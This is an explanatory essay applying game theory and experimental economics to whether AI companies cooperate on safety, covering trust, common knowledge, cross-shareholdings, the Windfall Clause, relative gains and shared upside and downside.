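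Several cooperative steps by a rival can build trust even if an opportunist might have taken any one of them. Suppose a company thinks there is only a 10 percent chance that its rival is safety-minded, and that a safety-minded rival is four times as likely as an opportunist to take each step, whatever the rival had done before. The company's estimate should rise to 31 percent after one step, 64 percent after two and 88 percent after three. The company can limit what it risks in the first step and raise the stakes as it learns more.

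### Knowing what the other knows

Two companies might each receive a confidential, favourable audit of the other. Each would then be 90 percent sure that the other is safety-minded, but wouldn't know whether the other had seen a similar report. If each thought a safety-minded rival was only 50 percent likely to trust it enough to cooperate, it would put the probability of the rival cooperating, p, at 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. That is below a threshold of 2/3, so both would defect.

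Now suppose the auditor reads both reports aloud to both companies in the same room. Each company then knows that the other trusts it, and knows that the other knows this too, so p can rise to 0.9 and both can cooperate, even though neither has learned anything new about the other's safety work. The contents of the reports have become *common knowledge*, which means that everyone knows them, knows that the others know them, and so on without end.

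Private messages can't quite achieve this if any of them might get lost. A company that writes to say it trusts its rival can't be sure the message arrived. A reply would confirm that it did, but then the rival would wonder whether its reply had arrived. A public announcement avoids the problem because everyone can see everyone else receiving it.

Statements that are easy to make can therefore be useful in a way that the calculation with Bayes' rule misses. Askell and colleagues think that common knowledge of a shared concern can be critical for starting cooperation, particularly between countries with different languages and cultures. They mention the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed themselves to avoiding an arms race. Signing was easy, so it is weak evidence of any one signatory's intentions. But people who already had the concern could now see that others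 shared it, and knew that others could see theirs. Joint statements by staff at several companies, like those of 2026, can help in the same way. They can't make a company care about safety, though, and an opportunist can sign a public statement as easily as a private one.

### How misread actions start spirals of distrust

Companies will sometimes misread each other. For example, a company that shortens its tests because it has found a faster method might look as if it were cutting corners. Suppose that two companies both intend to cooperate, but each mistakes the other's cooperation for defection 5 percent of the time. If each stops cooperating for good after the first apparent defection, the chance that cooperation survives seven rounds is 49 percent. If each waits until it sees two apparent defections in a row, the chance is 97 percent.

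An opportunist that knows its rival will overlook any single lapse can exploit that patience by defecting every other round. With payoffs of 3 for mutual cooperation, 5 for defecting alone and 0 for cooperating alone, the opportunist would average 4 per round and its patient rival 1.5. The patient company could protect itself by also counting lapses over a longer period.

How much a company should forgive also depends on how well it knows its rival. Suppose that safety-minded companies appear to defect 5 percent of the time, and opportunists 50 percent. After one apparent defection, a company that had been 90 percent sure its rival was safety-minded should be only 47 percent sure, while one that had been 99 percent sure should still be 91 percent sure. A misunderstanding that barely affects an old relationship can therefore end a new one, so companies that are just starting to cooperate have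 the most to gain from asking for an explanation before they retaliate.

A spiral can begin even before one company has misread another. Askell and colleagues warn that needlessly adversarial talk about AI development could become self-fulfilling. A company that hears often enough that its rivals are racing may cut its own safety work, and the rivals would then be responding to a real defection.

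### Conditional cooperators in the laboratory

Distrust can spiral only among conditional cooperators, people who cooperate more when others do. In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) measured how common such people are. They put 44 students at the University of Zurich into groups of four and gave each student 20 tokens to keep or contribute to a group project. Each token contributed paid 0.4 tokens to every member of the group, so the contributor lost 0.6 tokens while the group as a whole gained 0.6.

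Each student filled in a table of how much they would contribute for every possible average contribution by the other three in their group. The researchers randomly chose one student in each group whose table counted for real money, while the other three each contributed a single amount. The groups played only once, so nobody could have been trying to build a reputation.

Half of the students were conditional cooperators, who gave more when the others gave more. About 30 percent gave nothing, regardless of what the others did. Another 14 percent matched the others up to about half of their tokens, then gave less as the others gave more. Most of the conditional cooperators favoured themselves slightly. Only four matched the others exactly, and 12 percent of the entries in the conditional cooperators' tables were higher than the others' average.

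Fischbacher and colleagues used this to explain why contributions usually shrink when groups play repeatedly. For example, three people might each give exactly the average of what the others gave in the last round, while a fourth never gives anything. If the three start by giving 10 tokens each, they give 6.7 in the second round, 4.4 in the third and only 1.3 by the sixth. If seven companies matched their rivals in this way and an eighth never cooperated, safety effort would fall more slowly, but still by more than half in five rounds. The calculation assumes that companies copy the average of their rivals. If they compared themselves with a fixed standard instead, one company's refusal to cooperate would not reduce the others' effort in this way.

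### Do beliefs cause cooperation?

*Trust, Conflict, and Cooperation* (Balliet and Van Lange, 2012) combined 212 results on trust in Prisoner's Dilemmas and similar games. People who expected their partners to cooperate were much more likely to cooperate themselves, with a correlation of 0.58, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. The correlation between cooperation and a general tendency to trust others was only 0.26, so what someone expects of a particular partner matters more than how trusting they are in general.

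About two thirds of the results on expectations came from games that people played only once. A player who cares only about money should defect in such a game whatever they expect. Yet expectations correlated with cooperation just as strongly in these games as in repeated ones, and more strongly in Prisoner's Dilemmas with a greater conflict of interest. One explanation is that conditional cooperators dislike exploiting a cooperative partner. For them, the game is a Stag Hunt, so trust can change their choice.

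Another explanation is that people choose first and then assume that others are like them, which is called projection. If so, cooperators would expect cooperation, but that expectation wouldn't be why they cooperated. The assumption can be reasonable, since a person who knows nothing else about a group can treat their own choice as a sample of one. Pletzer (2018) discusses a third possibility, that people's concern for others shapes their expectations, which then affect how much they cooperate. Balliet and Van Lange found similar correlations between expectations and cooperation whether researchers asked about expectations before people chose (0.58) or after (0.55). That doesn't rule out projection, since people asked beforehand may already have decided what to do.

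Two of the experiments above provide better evidence of a causal effect. In the Zurich study, the same student gave different amounts depending on what the others gave, which projection can't explain. Yoder and Haynes assigned levels of trust at random by telling players how likely their partner was to be benign. Benign players were more likely to cooperate when told that this chance was higher. Because the level of trust was assigned, the difference must have come from the information.

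*Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Fréchette and Yuksel, 2021) studied what players expect of their partners as a game goes on. In the experiment, 302 students played Prisoner's Dilemmas that either lasted exactly eight rounds or continued after each round with probability 7/8. From the fifth game on, the students estimated in every round how likely their partner was to cooperate, after choosing their own move but before seeing their partner's. Accurate estimates improved their chance of winning extra money. Waiting until the fifth game to ask reduced the risk that the question would change how people played.

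On average, the students' beliefs were within about two percentage points of the real cooperation rate. They were less accurate at the start of each open-ended game, when they underestimated cooperation by 11 points even in the later games. When a student cooperated in the first round but their partner defected, the student's trust fell by more than 40 points on average. The students also anticipated the end of a game. After seven rounds of unbroken cooperation, they put the chance of cooperation in the eighth above 95 percent in the open-ended games, but below 60 percent when they knew the eighth round was the last.

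Cooperators and defectors had clearly different first-round beliefs in the open-ended games. In the fixed-length games, their average beliefs were statistically indistinguishable, which is hard to explain if people simply assume that everyone will do as they do. Of those who thought their partner would probably defect in the first round, 39 percent cooperated in the open-ended games and 55 percent in the fixed-length ones. An early version of the paper by Aoyagi and colleagues reported that people overestimate how many others use their own strategy, but the published abstract no longer mentions this. *Beliefs, learning, and personality in the indefinitely repeated prisoner's dilemma* (Gill and Rosokha, 2024) reports another experiment on repeated games, in which players were asked about whole strategies instead of single moves. Their beliefs were also fairly accurate and usually fitted what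 they did.

Payoffs also affect how much cooperation people expect, as the argument about shared upside requires. In *Social surplus determines cooperation rates in the one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, Charness, Rigotti and Rustichini (2016) had people play one of four games that differed only in the payoff from mutual cooperation. As that payoff rose, cooperation increased from 23 to 60 percent, and people's expectations of cooperation closely tracked the increase. This experiment alone can't separate the effect of higher trust from the direct appeal of a higher payoff. But together with the experiments that varied what people knew about their partners, it makes a good case that trust causes some cooperation, though probably less than a correlation of 0.58 would suggest.

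### From students to companies

Games between groups give the most direct reason for caution in applying these results to companies. Balliet and Van Lange found that the correlation between expecting cooperation and cooperating was 0.60 when individuals played each other, but 0.43 when groups did. One suggested reason is that people think more about winning when they act for a group. Executives, directors and investors all influence a company's decisions, so a chief executive who trusts a rival may still fail to persuade the others.

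The students also had much less at stake than companies do. Those in Zurich earned about $21 on average, those in the study by Aoyagi and colleagues earned about $35, and none could lose their job by trusting the wrong partner. An executive who delays a launch while a rival goes ahead may have to explain the lost revenue to a board, and so might demand more evidence than a student would before trusting the rival. But companies can investigate their rivals, hire auditors and sign contracts, none of which the students could do.

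Yoder and Haynes suggest that professional decision-makers may be more rational than students and so respond to signals more as Kydd's model predicts. This is possible, but practice alone may not bring people's behaviour closer to the model. The students played the game between 24 and 43 times, and their behaviour did not meaningfully change. Most were economics majors, whom the researchers considered more likely than the general population to understand the incentives.

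The laboratory games also leave out how companies change over time. A player in Yoder and Haynes's experiment stayed benign or hostile for a whole game, but a safety-minded company can replace its leaders or come under pressure from new investors, which makes older evidence about its intentions less reliable. Suppose a company is 80 percent sure that its rival is safety-minded, and that each year a safety-minded company has a 10 percent chance of becoming opportunistic. After two years without new evidence, the company should be only about 65 percent sure.

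## Shared upside: what companies gain when all of them cooperate

Companies that trust each other still need a reason to cooperate. That reason is the payoff *a* in the table, which a company gets when it and its rival both keep up their safety effort. For an AI developer, this payoff might be high because customers pay more for safe products, companies split the cost of safety research, the public has confidence in AI, or legislators see less need for strict rules.

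A benefit of this kind encourages a company to cooperate only if the company would lose it by defecting. Take the Stag Hunt with a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, in which a company has to be two thirds sure of its rival, and add a benefit worth 2:

| Who gets the benefit | a | b | c | d | Trust threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both companies, but only if both cooperate | 6 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2/5 |
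| Any company that cooperates | 6 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Any company whose rival cooperates | 6 | 0 | 5 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Every company, whatever happens | 6 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 2/3 |

If a careless company gets the benefit whenever its rival is careful, c rises as much as a, and the company is as tempted to defect as before.

### What a defector would gain too

Customers who can recognise a safe product will pay more for it whatever other companies sell, so both a and b rise. A lone cooperator might earn more than it would alongside a careful rival, because nobody else sells what these customers want. Askell and colleagues therefore list customers' willingness to pay under both low exposure and shared upside. But they doubt that most customers can judge an AI system, just as people can't judge the software that helps to fly an aeroplane. Customers who can't tell careful developers from careless ones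 pay both the same price, based on how safe they think AI products are in general. A careless company then collects part of the premium created by its rival's work. A reliable safety certificate would direct that premium to the careful companies.

Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (2025), point out that each company pays for its own safety measures but can't capture all their benefits. It may therefore spend too little on safety and rely on what others do. A published safety method is close to a *public good*, meaning that nobody can be kept from using it and one company's use leaves no less for the rest.

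Even so, a careless company may have little use for it. A cheaper way of testing for dangerous behaviour saves money only for companies that do the tests. If it saves each of them 1, a rises from 4 to 5 and b from 0 to 1, while c and d don't change, so the trust threshold falls from 2/3 to 1/3. Problems arise when research makes systems more capable as well as safer, which Blomquist and her co-authors call entanglement. For example, a technique that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it easier to sell. A defector can use the technique to improve its product and still skip the tests, so c rises too.

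Companies have less to gain from free-riding on a joint project when none of them would pay for it alone. Suppose a testing tool costs 2 to build and is worth 1.5 to each of two companies. Neither would build it alone, but if they split the cost, each comes out 0.5 ahead. A company that refuses to pay gets nothing, because its partner abandons the project. If the tool were worth 3 to each, either company would build it alone, so each would do best by letting the other pay.

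Askell and colleagues suggest that companies work together on shared benchmarks and datasets, countermeasures against fake media, and formal verification (proving mathematically that a system has certain properties). In 2019 they found little active collaboration of this kind, partly because companies had trouble separating research from product plans. Another option is to share results only with companies that meet an agreed standard. That would give each company a stronger reason to meet it, but careless companies' systems would be more dangerous than they need to be.

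It is hard to exclude a defecting company from the benefits of public confidence, at least until something goes wrong. Suppose confidence in AI is worth 2 to each company and lasts until any company's lapse becomes public. If lapses never become public, every company always has the 2 and the trust threshold stays at 0.67. The threshold falls to 0.52 if each lapse has a one in four chance of becoming public, to 0.43 if the chance is even, and to 0.40 if exposure is certain. Moderately good detection therefore achieves most of the possible reduction, provided that the public reacts to a lapse and doesn't wait for a disaster.

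Companies in several industries have regulated themselves to avoid government rules, as Askell and colleagues note. But when legislators drop a bill, careless companies benefit along with careful ones. Dropping it may also remove a penalty that lowered c and d, the payoffs for defecting. Suppose the original values of 3 and 2 already include an expected fine of 1, and that repealing the rules removes the fine and saves every company 1 in paperwork. The payoffs become a = 5, b = 1, c = 5 and d = 4. A company that is certain its rival will cooperate now does equally well by cooperating or defecting, and a company with any doubt does better by defecting.

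A regulator could avoid this by easing the rules only for companies that pass inspection and tightening them again for any that later fail. Askell and colleagues mention that suppliers could also reward individual companies with early access to the newest generation of computing power.

Cooperation can increase the companies' total payoff but leave one of them worse off unless they share the gains. Suppose mutual cooperation is worth 8 to one company and 2 to the other, and mutual defection is worth 3 to each. Together they gain 4 by cooperating, but the second company loses 1. Askell and colleagues observe that the companies may still reach a bargain if they can redistribute the gains. If the first company paid the second 2 on the condition that both cooperate, they would end up with 6 and 4.

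### Owning part of a rival

If two companies each own a share s of the other, each receives 1 − s of its own profit and s of its rival's. In the Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, each company still gets a = 3 when both cooperate and d = 1 when both defect, because it gives up as much profit as it receives. But a company that cooperates alone gets 5s instead of 0, and the defector gets 5(1 − s) instead of 5.

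| Share of the other company (s) | a | b | c | d | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 0 | 5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.1 | 3 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.3 | 3 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 1 | Chicken |
| 0.5 | 3 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 | No dilemma |

Profit sharing therefore belongs under low exposure and low advantage, although it sounds like a way to increase shared upside. When s is above 0.4, a company does better by cooperating whatever its rival does. When s is between 0.2 and 0.4, the game is Chicken, and trust becomes harmful because a company that expects its rival to cooperate does better by not cooperating. At s = 0.3, for example, a company should cooperate only if it thinks its rival is less than 50 percent likely to cooperate.

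With payoffs of a = 4, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 2, the same range of shares produces a better result, a Stag Hunt, in which trust helps. On these payoffs, a company gains only 1 by defecting against a cooperator and 2 by defecting against a defector, so a modest shareholding removes the incentive to defect against a cooperator. In the first example those gains are 2 and 1, so the same shareholding instead removes the incentive to defect against a defector.

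In practice, when one AI company owns shares in another, the second usually owns none in the first. According to court filings made public in March 2025, Google owned about 14 percent of Anthropic, without voting rights. Microsoft, which also develops its own models, held about 27 percent of OpenAI after OpenAI's restructuring in October 2025, and in November 2025 it agreed to invest up to $5 billion in Anthropic. Later share issues may have changed these percentages.

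A one-way stake changes only the investor's incentives. In the first example, an investor that owns a share s of its rival gets 5s if it cooperates while the rival defects, and 1 + s if both defect. It therefore does better by cooperating with a rival that defects once s is above 1/4. If the rival cooperates, the investor does better by cooperating too only when s is above 2/3, because 3 + 3s then exceeds 5. The rival still does better by defecting, whatever the investor does. With these payoffs, a 14 percent stake changes neither company's choice, and a 27 percent stake leads the investor to cooperate while the rival defects.

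A shareholder with equal stakes in two rivals has better incentives, because it cares about their combined profit, which is 6 if both cooperate, 5 if one defects and 2 if both defect. But such a shareholder would need enough votes to change what the companies do. It would also prefer them not to undercut each other's prices, since a customer who moves from one to the other brings it no new profit. Large stakes of this kind could therefore make AI companies safer but also raise their prices, which gives antitrust authorities a reason to object.

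### The Windfall Clause

O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, proposed that AI companies promise in advance to give away part of any profits so large that only a fundamental breakthrough in AI could produce them. The money would benefit humanity broadly, and the companies' rivals would have no special claim on it. The amount depends on a company's profits as a fraction of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year:

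| Profits as a share of gross world product | Donated from profits in this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

In their example, a company earns $5 trillion in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion, and donates $488 billion. They calculate that if the company had a 1 percent chance of ever earning that much, the promise would have cost it about $650 million in 2019, roughly 60 percent more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. They compare the promise to a stock option, which is cheap to grant because it will probably never be worth much.

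O'Keefe and colleagues wanted to spread the benefits of AI and cushion people who lose their jobs to it. Whether their clause would also make companies more careful depends on how much the companies care about the recipients. If they don't care at all, donating half of all profits only halves their payoffs, from 3, 0, 5 and 1 to 1.5, 0, 2.5 and 0.5, and they still face the same Prisoner's Dilemma.

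Suppose instead that a company values a donated dollar half as much as one it keeps, whoever donates it. If both companies give away half their profits, each effectively gets three quarters of the value of its own profit and one quarter of the value of its rival's. This is equivalent to each owning a quarter of the other, and the game becomes Chicken. The $488 billion in the example is only about 10 percent of the company's profit, which is equivalent to a cross-holding of 5 percent, so the game remains a Prisoner's Dilemma.

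Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by considering much larger donations. They add the clause to the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, in which companies give up speed for safety and the winner's level of safety is the probability of avoiding a disaster. In that model, a company with a narrow lead cuts safety to stay ahead. The clause reduces the difference between winning and losing, so the leader has less reason to cut safety.

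For example, suppose two companies each consider the other's victory half as bad as a disaster. The leader's advantage in capability is 0.2, on a scale where full safety means giving up 1. By Bova and colleagues' formulas, the leader then chooses a safety level of 0.4, which means a 60 percent chance of disaster. Suppose each company also considers giving the prize away 40 percent as bad as a disaster. If the winner has to donate 71 percent of the prize, the leader chooses full safety. Its expected payoff rises from 0.40 to 0.71 and the loser's from 0.20 to 0.57, because a smaller share of a certain prize is worth more than all of a prize that has only a 40 percent chance of arriving. Donating 10 percent would lower the chance of disaster only from 60 to 57 percent.

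A company that stayed out of such a clause would benefit from its rivals' caution without owing anything. Bova and colleagues therefore suggest that the clause take effect only if every competitor signs, so each company compares everyone signing with no one signing. In their central two-company case, companies that don't yet know who is ahead would agree to give away the entire prize if they considered donating it at most about 40 percent as bad as a disaster.

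Both groups of researchers worry that the winner would break its promise. O'Keefe and colleagues expect companies to look for loopholes, and Bova and colleagues add that the windfall might make a company powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it. The incentive to be careful depends on companies believing that the winner will share the prize, so doubts about enforcement would weaken it from the start. A promise to help a rival that gets there first, such as OpenAI's, would similarly narrow the difference between winning and losing, and it has the same weakness.

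### If a company wants to beat its rivals

The discussion so far has assumed that each company cares only about its own payoff. In 1988 the political scientist Joseph Grieco argued that states also care how much their partners gain. A state may turn down an agreement that benefits both sides if its partner would benefit more, for fear that the partner will use the advantage against it later. AI companies that want to be first could reason the same way.

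A simple version of this concern subtracts k times the rival's payoff from the company's own. The Stag Hunt with a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2 then has these payoffs:

- a = 4 − 4k
- b = −3k
- c = 3
- d = 2 − 2k

The payoff c doesn't change, because the rival gets nothing when it cooperates alone. At k = 0.1, the trust threshold rises from 0.67 to 0.78, and at k = 0.2 it reaches 0.92. Above k = 1/4, c is larger than a and the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, so a company does better by defecting even if it trusts its rival completely. At k = 1, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both worth 0, and the companies have no common interest.

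Shared upside is also worth less to companies that care about relative gains. Suppose a company subtracts k times its rival's payoff from its own. If a, the payoff each company gets when both cooperate, rises by 1, the company counts only 1 − k of that as a gain. With k at 1/2, a would have to exceed 6 before the company preferred cooperating with a cooperative rival to exploiting it, compared with 3 if it ignored its rival's payoff. Owning part of a rival has the opposite effect, because the company then benefits when its rival does well.

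Two replies appeared in 1991. In one, Duncan Snidal argued that relative gains matter much less when there are more than two states, because a state that falls slightly behind one partner may still pull ahead of all the others. If a company spreads its concern evenly over seven rivals, each gets a weight of k/7, and a deal with any one of them stays a Stag Hunt until k exceeds 7/4. This is more encouraging for research partnerships between pairs of companies than for an agreement that covers all eight. Under such an agreement, a lone defector gets 3 while each of the others gets 0, so the defector gains on every rival at once and the limit on k is again 1/4.

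Robert Powell argued that states don't value relative gains for their own sake. They worry about them when a rival could use a small advantage now to inflict a larger loss on them later, as it could if war would do it little harm. When war would be too harmful to be worthwhile, the same states can accept unequal gains. Whether AI companies can accept them similarly depends on what a rival can do with a lead. A modest difference is tolerable if the rival can only sell more for a few months, but even a small one is dangerous if the rival can use better models to build still better ones faster than anybody can catch up.

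Askell and colleagues list an "unwarranted focus on relative gains" among the misconceptions the industry should correct. Going by Powell's reply, whether that focus is unwarranted depends on whether leads last. The reply is also a reason not to count the same loss twice. If b already includes the customers a cautious company will lose to its rival, subtracting the rival's profit as well exaggerates the temptation to race. The subtraction makes sense only for harm the payoffs leave out, or for executives who simply want to win.

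### What happens when researchers raise a

The most direct evidence on shared upside comes from an experiment that changed a and nothing else in the table of payoffs. Dal Bó and Fréchette, in *The Evolution of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games* (2011), had 266 people play dozens of repeated Prisoner's Dilemmas with changing partners. Mutual cooperation paid 32, 40 or 48 points. The other payoffs were always b = 12, c = 50 and d = 25, and after each round the game continued with a probability δ of either 1/2 or 3/4. A later analysis, which their survey of such experiments reports, estimated how many players followed each of eleven possible plans. The thresholds below follow from the formula for repeated play:

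| a | Trust threshold, δ = 1/2 | Players who always defected, δ = 1/2 | Trust threshold, δ = 3/4 | Players who always defected, δ = 3/4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | None (cooperating never pays) | 91% | 0.81 | 66% |
| 40 | 0.72 | 76% | 0.27 | 11% |
| 48 | 0.38 | 49% | 0.16 | 0% |

Raising the shared gain, a, by half eliminated unconditional defection when the game was likely to continue. When it was likely to end soon, half the players still always defected at the highest a, even though the threshold was only 0.38. A larger shared gain therefore reduced unconditional defection most among people who expected to meet again.

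The survey covers 32 combinations of payoffs and continuation probabilities, so it also offers evidence on which payoff matters most. Dal Bó and Fréchette measure the temptation to defect (c − a) and the loss from being cheated (d − b) as fractions of the joint gain (a − d). Raising a lowers both fractions because it enlarges the joint gain, and it lowers the first further because it shrinks the temptation. When their estimates for players' seventh repeated game are applied to a Prisoner's Dilemma with a = 3, b = 0, c = 5 and d = 1, raising a by half a point adds about 6 percentage points to cooperation in the first round. Lowering d by the same amount adds 5, lowering c adds 3 and raising b adds 2. These figures are rough because the researchers fitted one average effect to very different games, but the estimated effects of shared upside (a) and shared downside (d) are larger than those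 of the other two payoffs.

Research on this question goes back to Anatol Rapoport and Albert Chammah, who in 1965 published experiments in which pairs of students played the same Prisoner's Dilemma 300 times. Cooperation was more common when the payoff for mutual cooperation was higher, or when the payoff for exploiting a partner or for mutual defection was lower. Players could retaliate in later rounds, so the payoffs affected both what a player gained in a round and how much the player stood to lose by provoking a partner.

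### Single rounds and the effect of d

Cooperation in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma rose when Charness and colleagues raised a, the payoff for mutual cooperation, though this change shouldn't affect people who care only about money. Gächter, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Payoff Parameters for Cooperation in the One-Shot Prisoner's Dilemma*, point out that a higher a both widens the gap between mutual cooperation and mutual defection and reduces the gain from cheating a cooperator, so the two effects are hard to separate. The same problem affects a study by Engel and Zhurakhovska, who varied only d, the payoff for mutual defection, over eleven games. Cooperation fell as d rose, but a higher d both narrows the joint gain and increases how much a player loses by cooperating alone rather than defecting along with the other player.

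Gächter and colleagues tried to separate these effects with eight games. Mutual cooperation always paid 500. They set d at 200 or 400, c at 600 or 800, and b at either 45 or 10 percent of d. For one study, they recruited 162 students at the University of Nottingham and 160 online workers to play all eight games, without learning any results until the end. Three of the students and 39 of the workers dropped out along the way. In a second study, 1,609 online workers each played one game. Averaging over the other payoffs gives these changes in cooperation, in percentage points:

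| Change in payoffs | Students | Online workers, eight games | Online workers, one game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger joint gain (d at 200, not 400) | +10 | +5 | +8 |
| Less temptation (c at 600, not 800) | +9 | +11 | 0 |
| Less risk (b at 45% of d, not 10%) | +2 | +3 | +1 |

Only the joint gain had a statistically significant effect in every group. Temptation mattered to people who saw all eight games, perhaps because comparing them drew attention to it, but not to people who saw only one. An earlier draft, *Risk, Temptation, and Efficiency in Prisoner's Dilemmas* (2020), concluded that temptation mattered most. AI companies face one game and have no others to compare it with, so the one-game results are probably the better guide.

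Because a never changed, this is evidence about shared downside at least as much as shared upside. Halving d also halved the number of points a lone cooperator lost by not defecting, since b stayed at the same percentage of d. But that loss can't explain the whole effect. Two of the games had the same c and nearly equal losses, of 180 points when d was 200 and 220 points when d was 400. Cooperation was still higher with the lower d, by 7 percentage points among the students, 10 among the workers who played every game and 17 among those who played once.

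Players also expected more cooperation from their partners when the joint gain was larger. Gächter and colleagues estimate that these higher expectations account for 37 percent of the joint gain's effect on the students' choices, and for 23 and 15 percent in the two groups of online workers. The estimates assume that nothing else affects both expectations and choices. If the estimates are right, most of the effect of a larger joint gain on behaviour does not come from increased trust.

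*Risk and Temptation* (Mengel, 2018), another large comparison, combined 96 Prisoner's Dilemma studies with more than 3,500 participants in total. Exposure, the risk of cooperating alone, best explained the differences in cooperation between one-shot games, while the temptation to defect best explained those between games of a known length. In a summary for the LSE Business Review, Mengel recommended that policymakers concentrate on reducing the risk. One example in the summary is a television game show in which two finalists each choose to split a jackpot or steal it. A contestant whose opponent steals goes home with nothing either way, so splitting carries no extra risk, and contestants split surprisingly often.

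Gächter and colleagues reanalysed Mengel's 73 games in which players met once or changed partners every round. In 36 of them, the payoffs met the usual conditions for a Prisoner's Dilemma and mutual cooperation produced the largest total. In those 36, the estimated effect of risk was less than a fifth as large and no longer statistically significant, while the joint gain still had a weakly significant effect. Risk seemed to matter more in games where one player defecting produced at least as large a total as both cooperating. Mengel's advice may therefore suit an AI market in which one company racing ahead would earn more than two careful companies combined, but the joint gain looks like the better target if the two careful companies would earn more.

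### Stag Hunts with the same threshold

In a Stag Hunt, the trust threshold should capture everything about the payoffs that matters to a player who wants the most money. Raymond Battalio, Larry Samuelson and John Van Huyck tested this in 2001 with three games that all had a threshold of 0.8. Mutual cooperation always paid 45 and cooperating alone paid 0. The payoffs for defecting were:

| Game | c | d | Lost by cooperating with a defector (d − b) |
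|---|---|---|---|
| High stakes | 35 | 40 | 40 |
| Medium stakes | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Low stakes | 42 | 12 | 12 |

Players met changing partners over many rounds. Groups in the high-stakes game settled on mutual defection most reliably, and cooperation survived most often in the low-stakes game. The low-stakes game had the highest c, which should have made cooperation less attractive, so its lower d appears to have mattered more. Battalio and his co-authors explain the difference by how much a player loses from a wrong choice. With d at 40, a player who cooperated with a defector lost a lot and quickly stopped cooperating. With d at 12, the loss was smaller, so players could keep cooperating for longer, which gave their partners time to join them.

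## Shared downside: when the fear of a common disaster helps and when it does not

Companies may also cooperate because they fear what would happen if none of them did. In the table of payoffs, this means a low *d*, and players in two-person games cooperated more when researchers lowered it. Researchers can set each payoff separately, but the prospect of an AI accident can change *b* and *c* as well as *d*, because one careless company may be enough to cause an accident and careful companies may suffer too.

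### Who bears the loss

| Loss | Who bears it | Payoffs it lowers |
|---|---|---|
| Damages and fines | The company that caused the harm | c and d |
| A scandal that discredits AI products | Every company, careful or not | b, c and d |
| Harsh new regulation | Every company, but careless ones have more to change | c and d, and b to a lesser extent |
| A catastrophe | Every company and the public | b, c and d |

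In the Stag Hunt with a = 4, b = 0, c = 3 and d = 2, the trust threshold is 2/3. Suppose that any careless company will cause a scandal. If customers blame only the careless companies and each of these loses 2, then c falls to 1 and d to 0, and a company no longer needs any trust to cooperate. If customers lose faith in all AI products, a careful company with a careless rival also loses 2, so b falls to −2. Even this indiscriminate blame helps, but it lowers the threshold only to 2/5, as does the certain loss of public confidence considered under shared upside.

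The effect of regulation depends on what the new rules require. A careful company loses little from a rule that requires tests it already runs, but it loses as much as any other company from a ban on a whole class of systems.

A private loss doesn't always make people careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), unsafe development earns more points in every round but exposes only that player to a growing risk of a setback. Two players who always develop safely can expect 59 points each. Two who never do can expect 68 points each multiplied by their chance of avoiding a setback, so they do worse than the safe pair if the risk is above about 13 percent. The main finding is that falling behind leads players to develop unsafely. One possible reason is that a player who is already losing has less to lose from a setback.

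### Losses too large to pay

A company that cares only about profit ignores any harm from a disaster beyond what the company itself can lose. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is at most $1 billion. A precaution that costs $5 billion and halves the risk would save the world $50 billion on average but save the company at most $500 million, so the company would not take it. Making the possible disaster ten times worse would not change the company's calculation. Askell and colleagues note that such a limit could lead companies to give too little weight to the most extreme risks.

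A disaster that harms a company's own customers, staff and premises hurts the company even if nobody sues. But the company still considers only its own losses. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) assumes that a disaster affects firms only by ending their future profits, and notes that restraint would be easier to sustain if firms also cared about society's losses.

Tan (2025), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, proposes private liability for unsafe deployment. In Tan's model of a race between two players, each loses D in a disaster, so the liability has to reach 2D to cover the whole loss. Nobody could collect that sum after a disaster that ended civilisation. Tan replies that a company can't tell in advance whether a failure would be existential or merely large, and that the same carelessness causes both, so liability for the smaller kind discourages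 both. This is a reasonable argument for liability, but a company can't pay more than it has, so raising damages beyond the point of bankruptcy wouldn't deter it any further.

### A model of a common disaster

A simple model shows how a disaster that hurts everyone changes companies' incentives. Its numbers are illustrative, not estimates of any real risk. If we ignore disasters, two companies get 5 each when both cooperate or both defect. If only one defects, it gets 8 and the cooperator gets 2.

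Let L be what each company would lose in a disaster. If both cooperate, there is no risk. If one defects, the chance of disaster is r₁, and if both defect, it is r₂. The payoffs are then:

- a = 5
- b = 2 − r₁L
- c = 8 − r₁L
- d = 5 − r₂L

The lone cooperator suffers the same expected loss as the defector, because the disaster hits both. Different values of r₁, r₂ and L produce all the games described earlier:

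| r₁ | r₂ | L | a | b | c | d | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 20 | 5 | 0 | 6 | 1 | Prisoner's Dilemma |
| 0.1 | 0.2 | 40 | 5 | −2 | 4 | −3 | No dilemma: cooperating is always best |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 40 | 5 | −2 | 4 | 1 | Stag Hunt with a trust threshold of 3/4 |
| 0.02 | 0.2 | 40 | 5 | 1.2 | 7.2 | −3 | Chicken |

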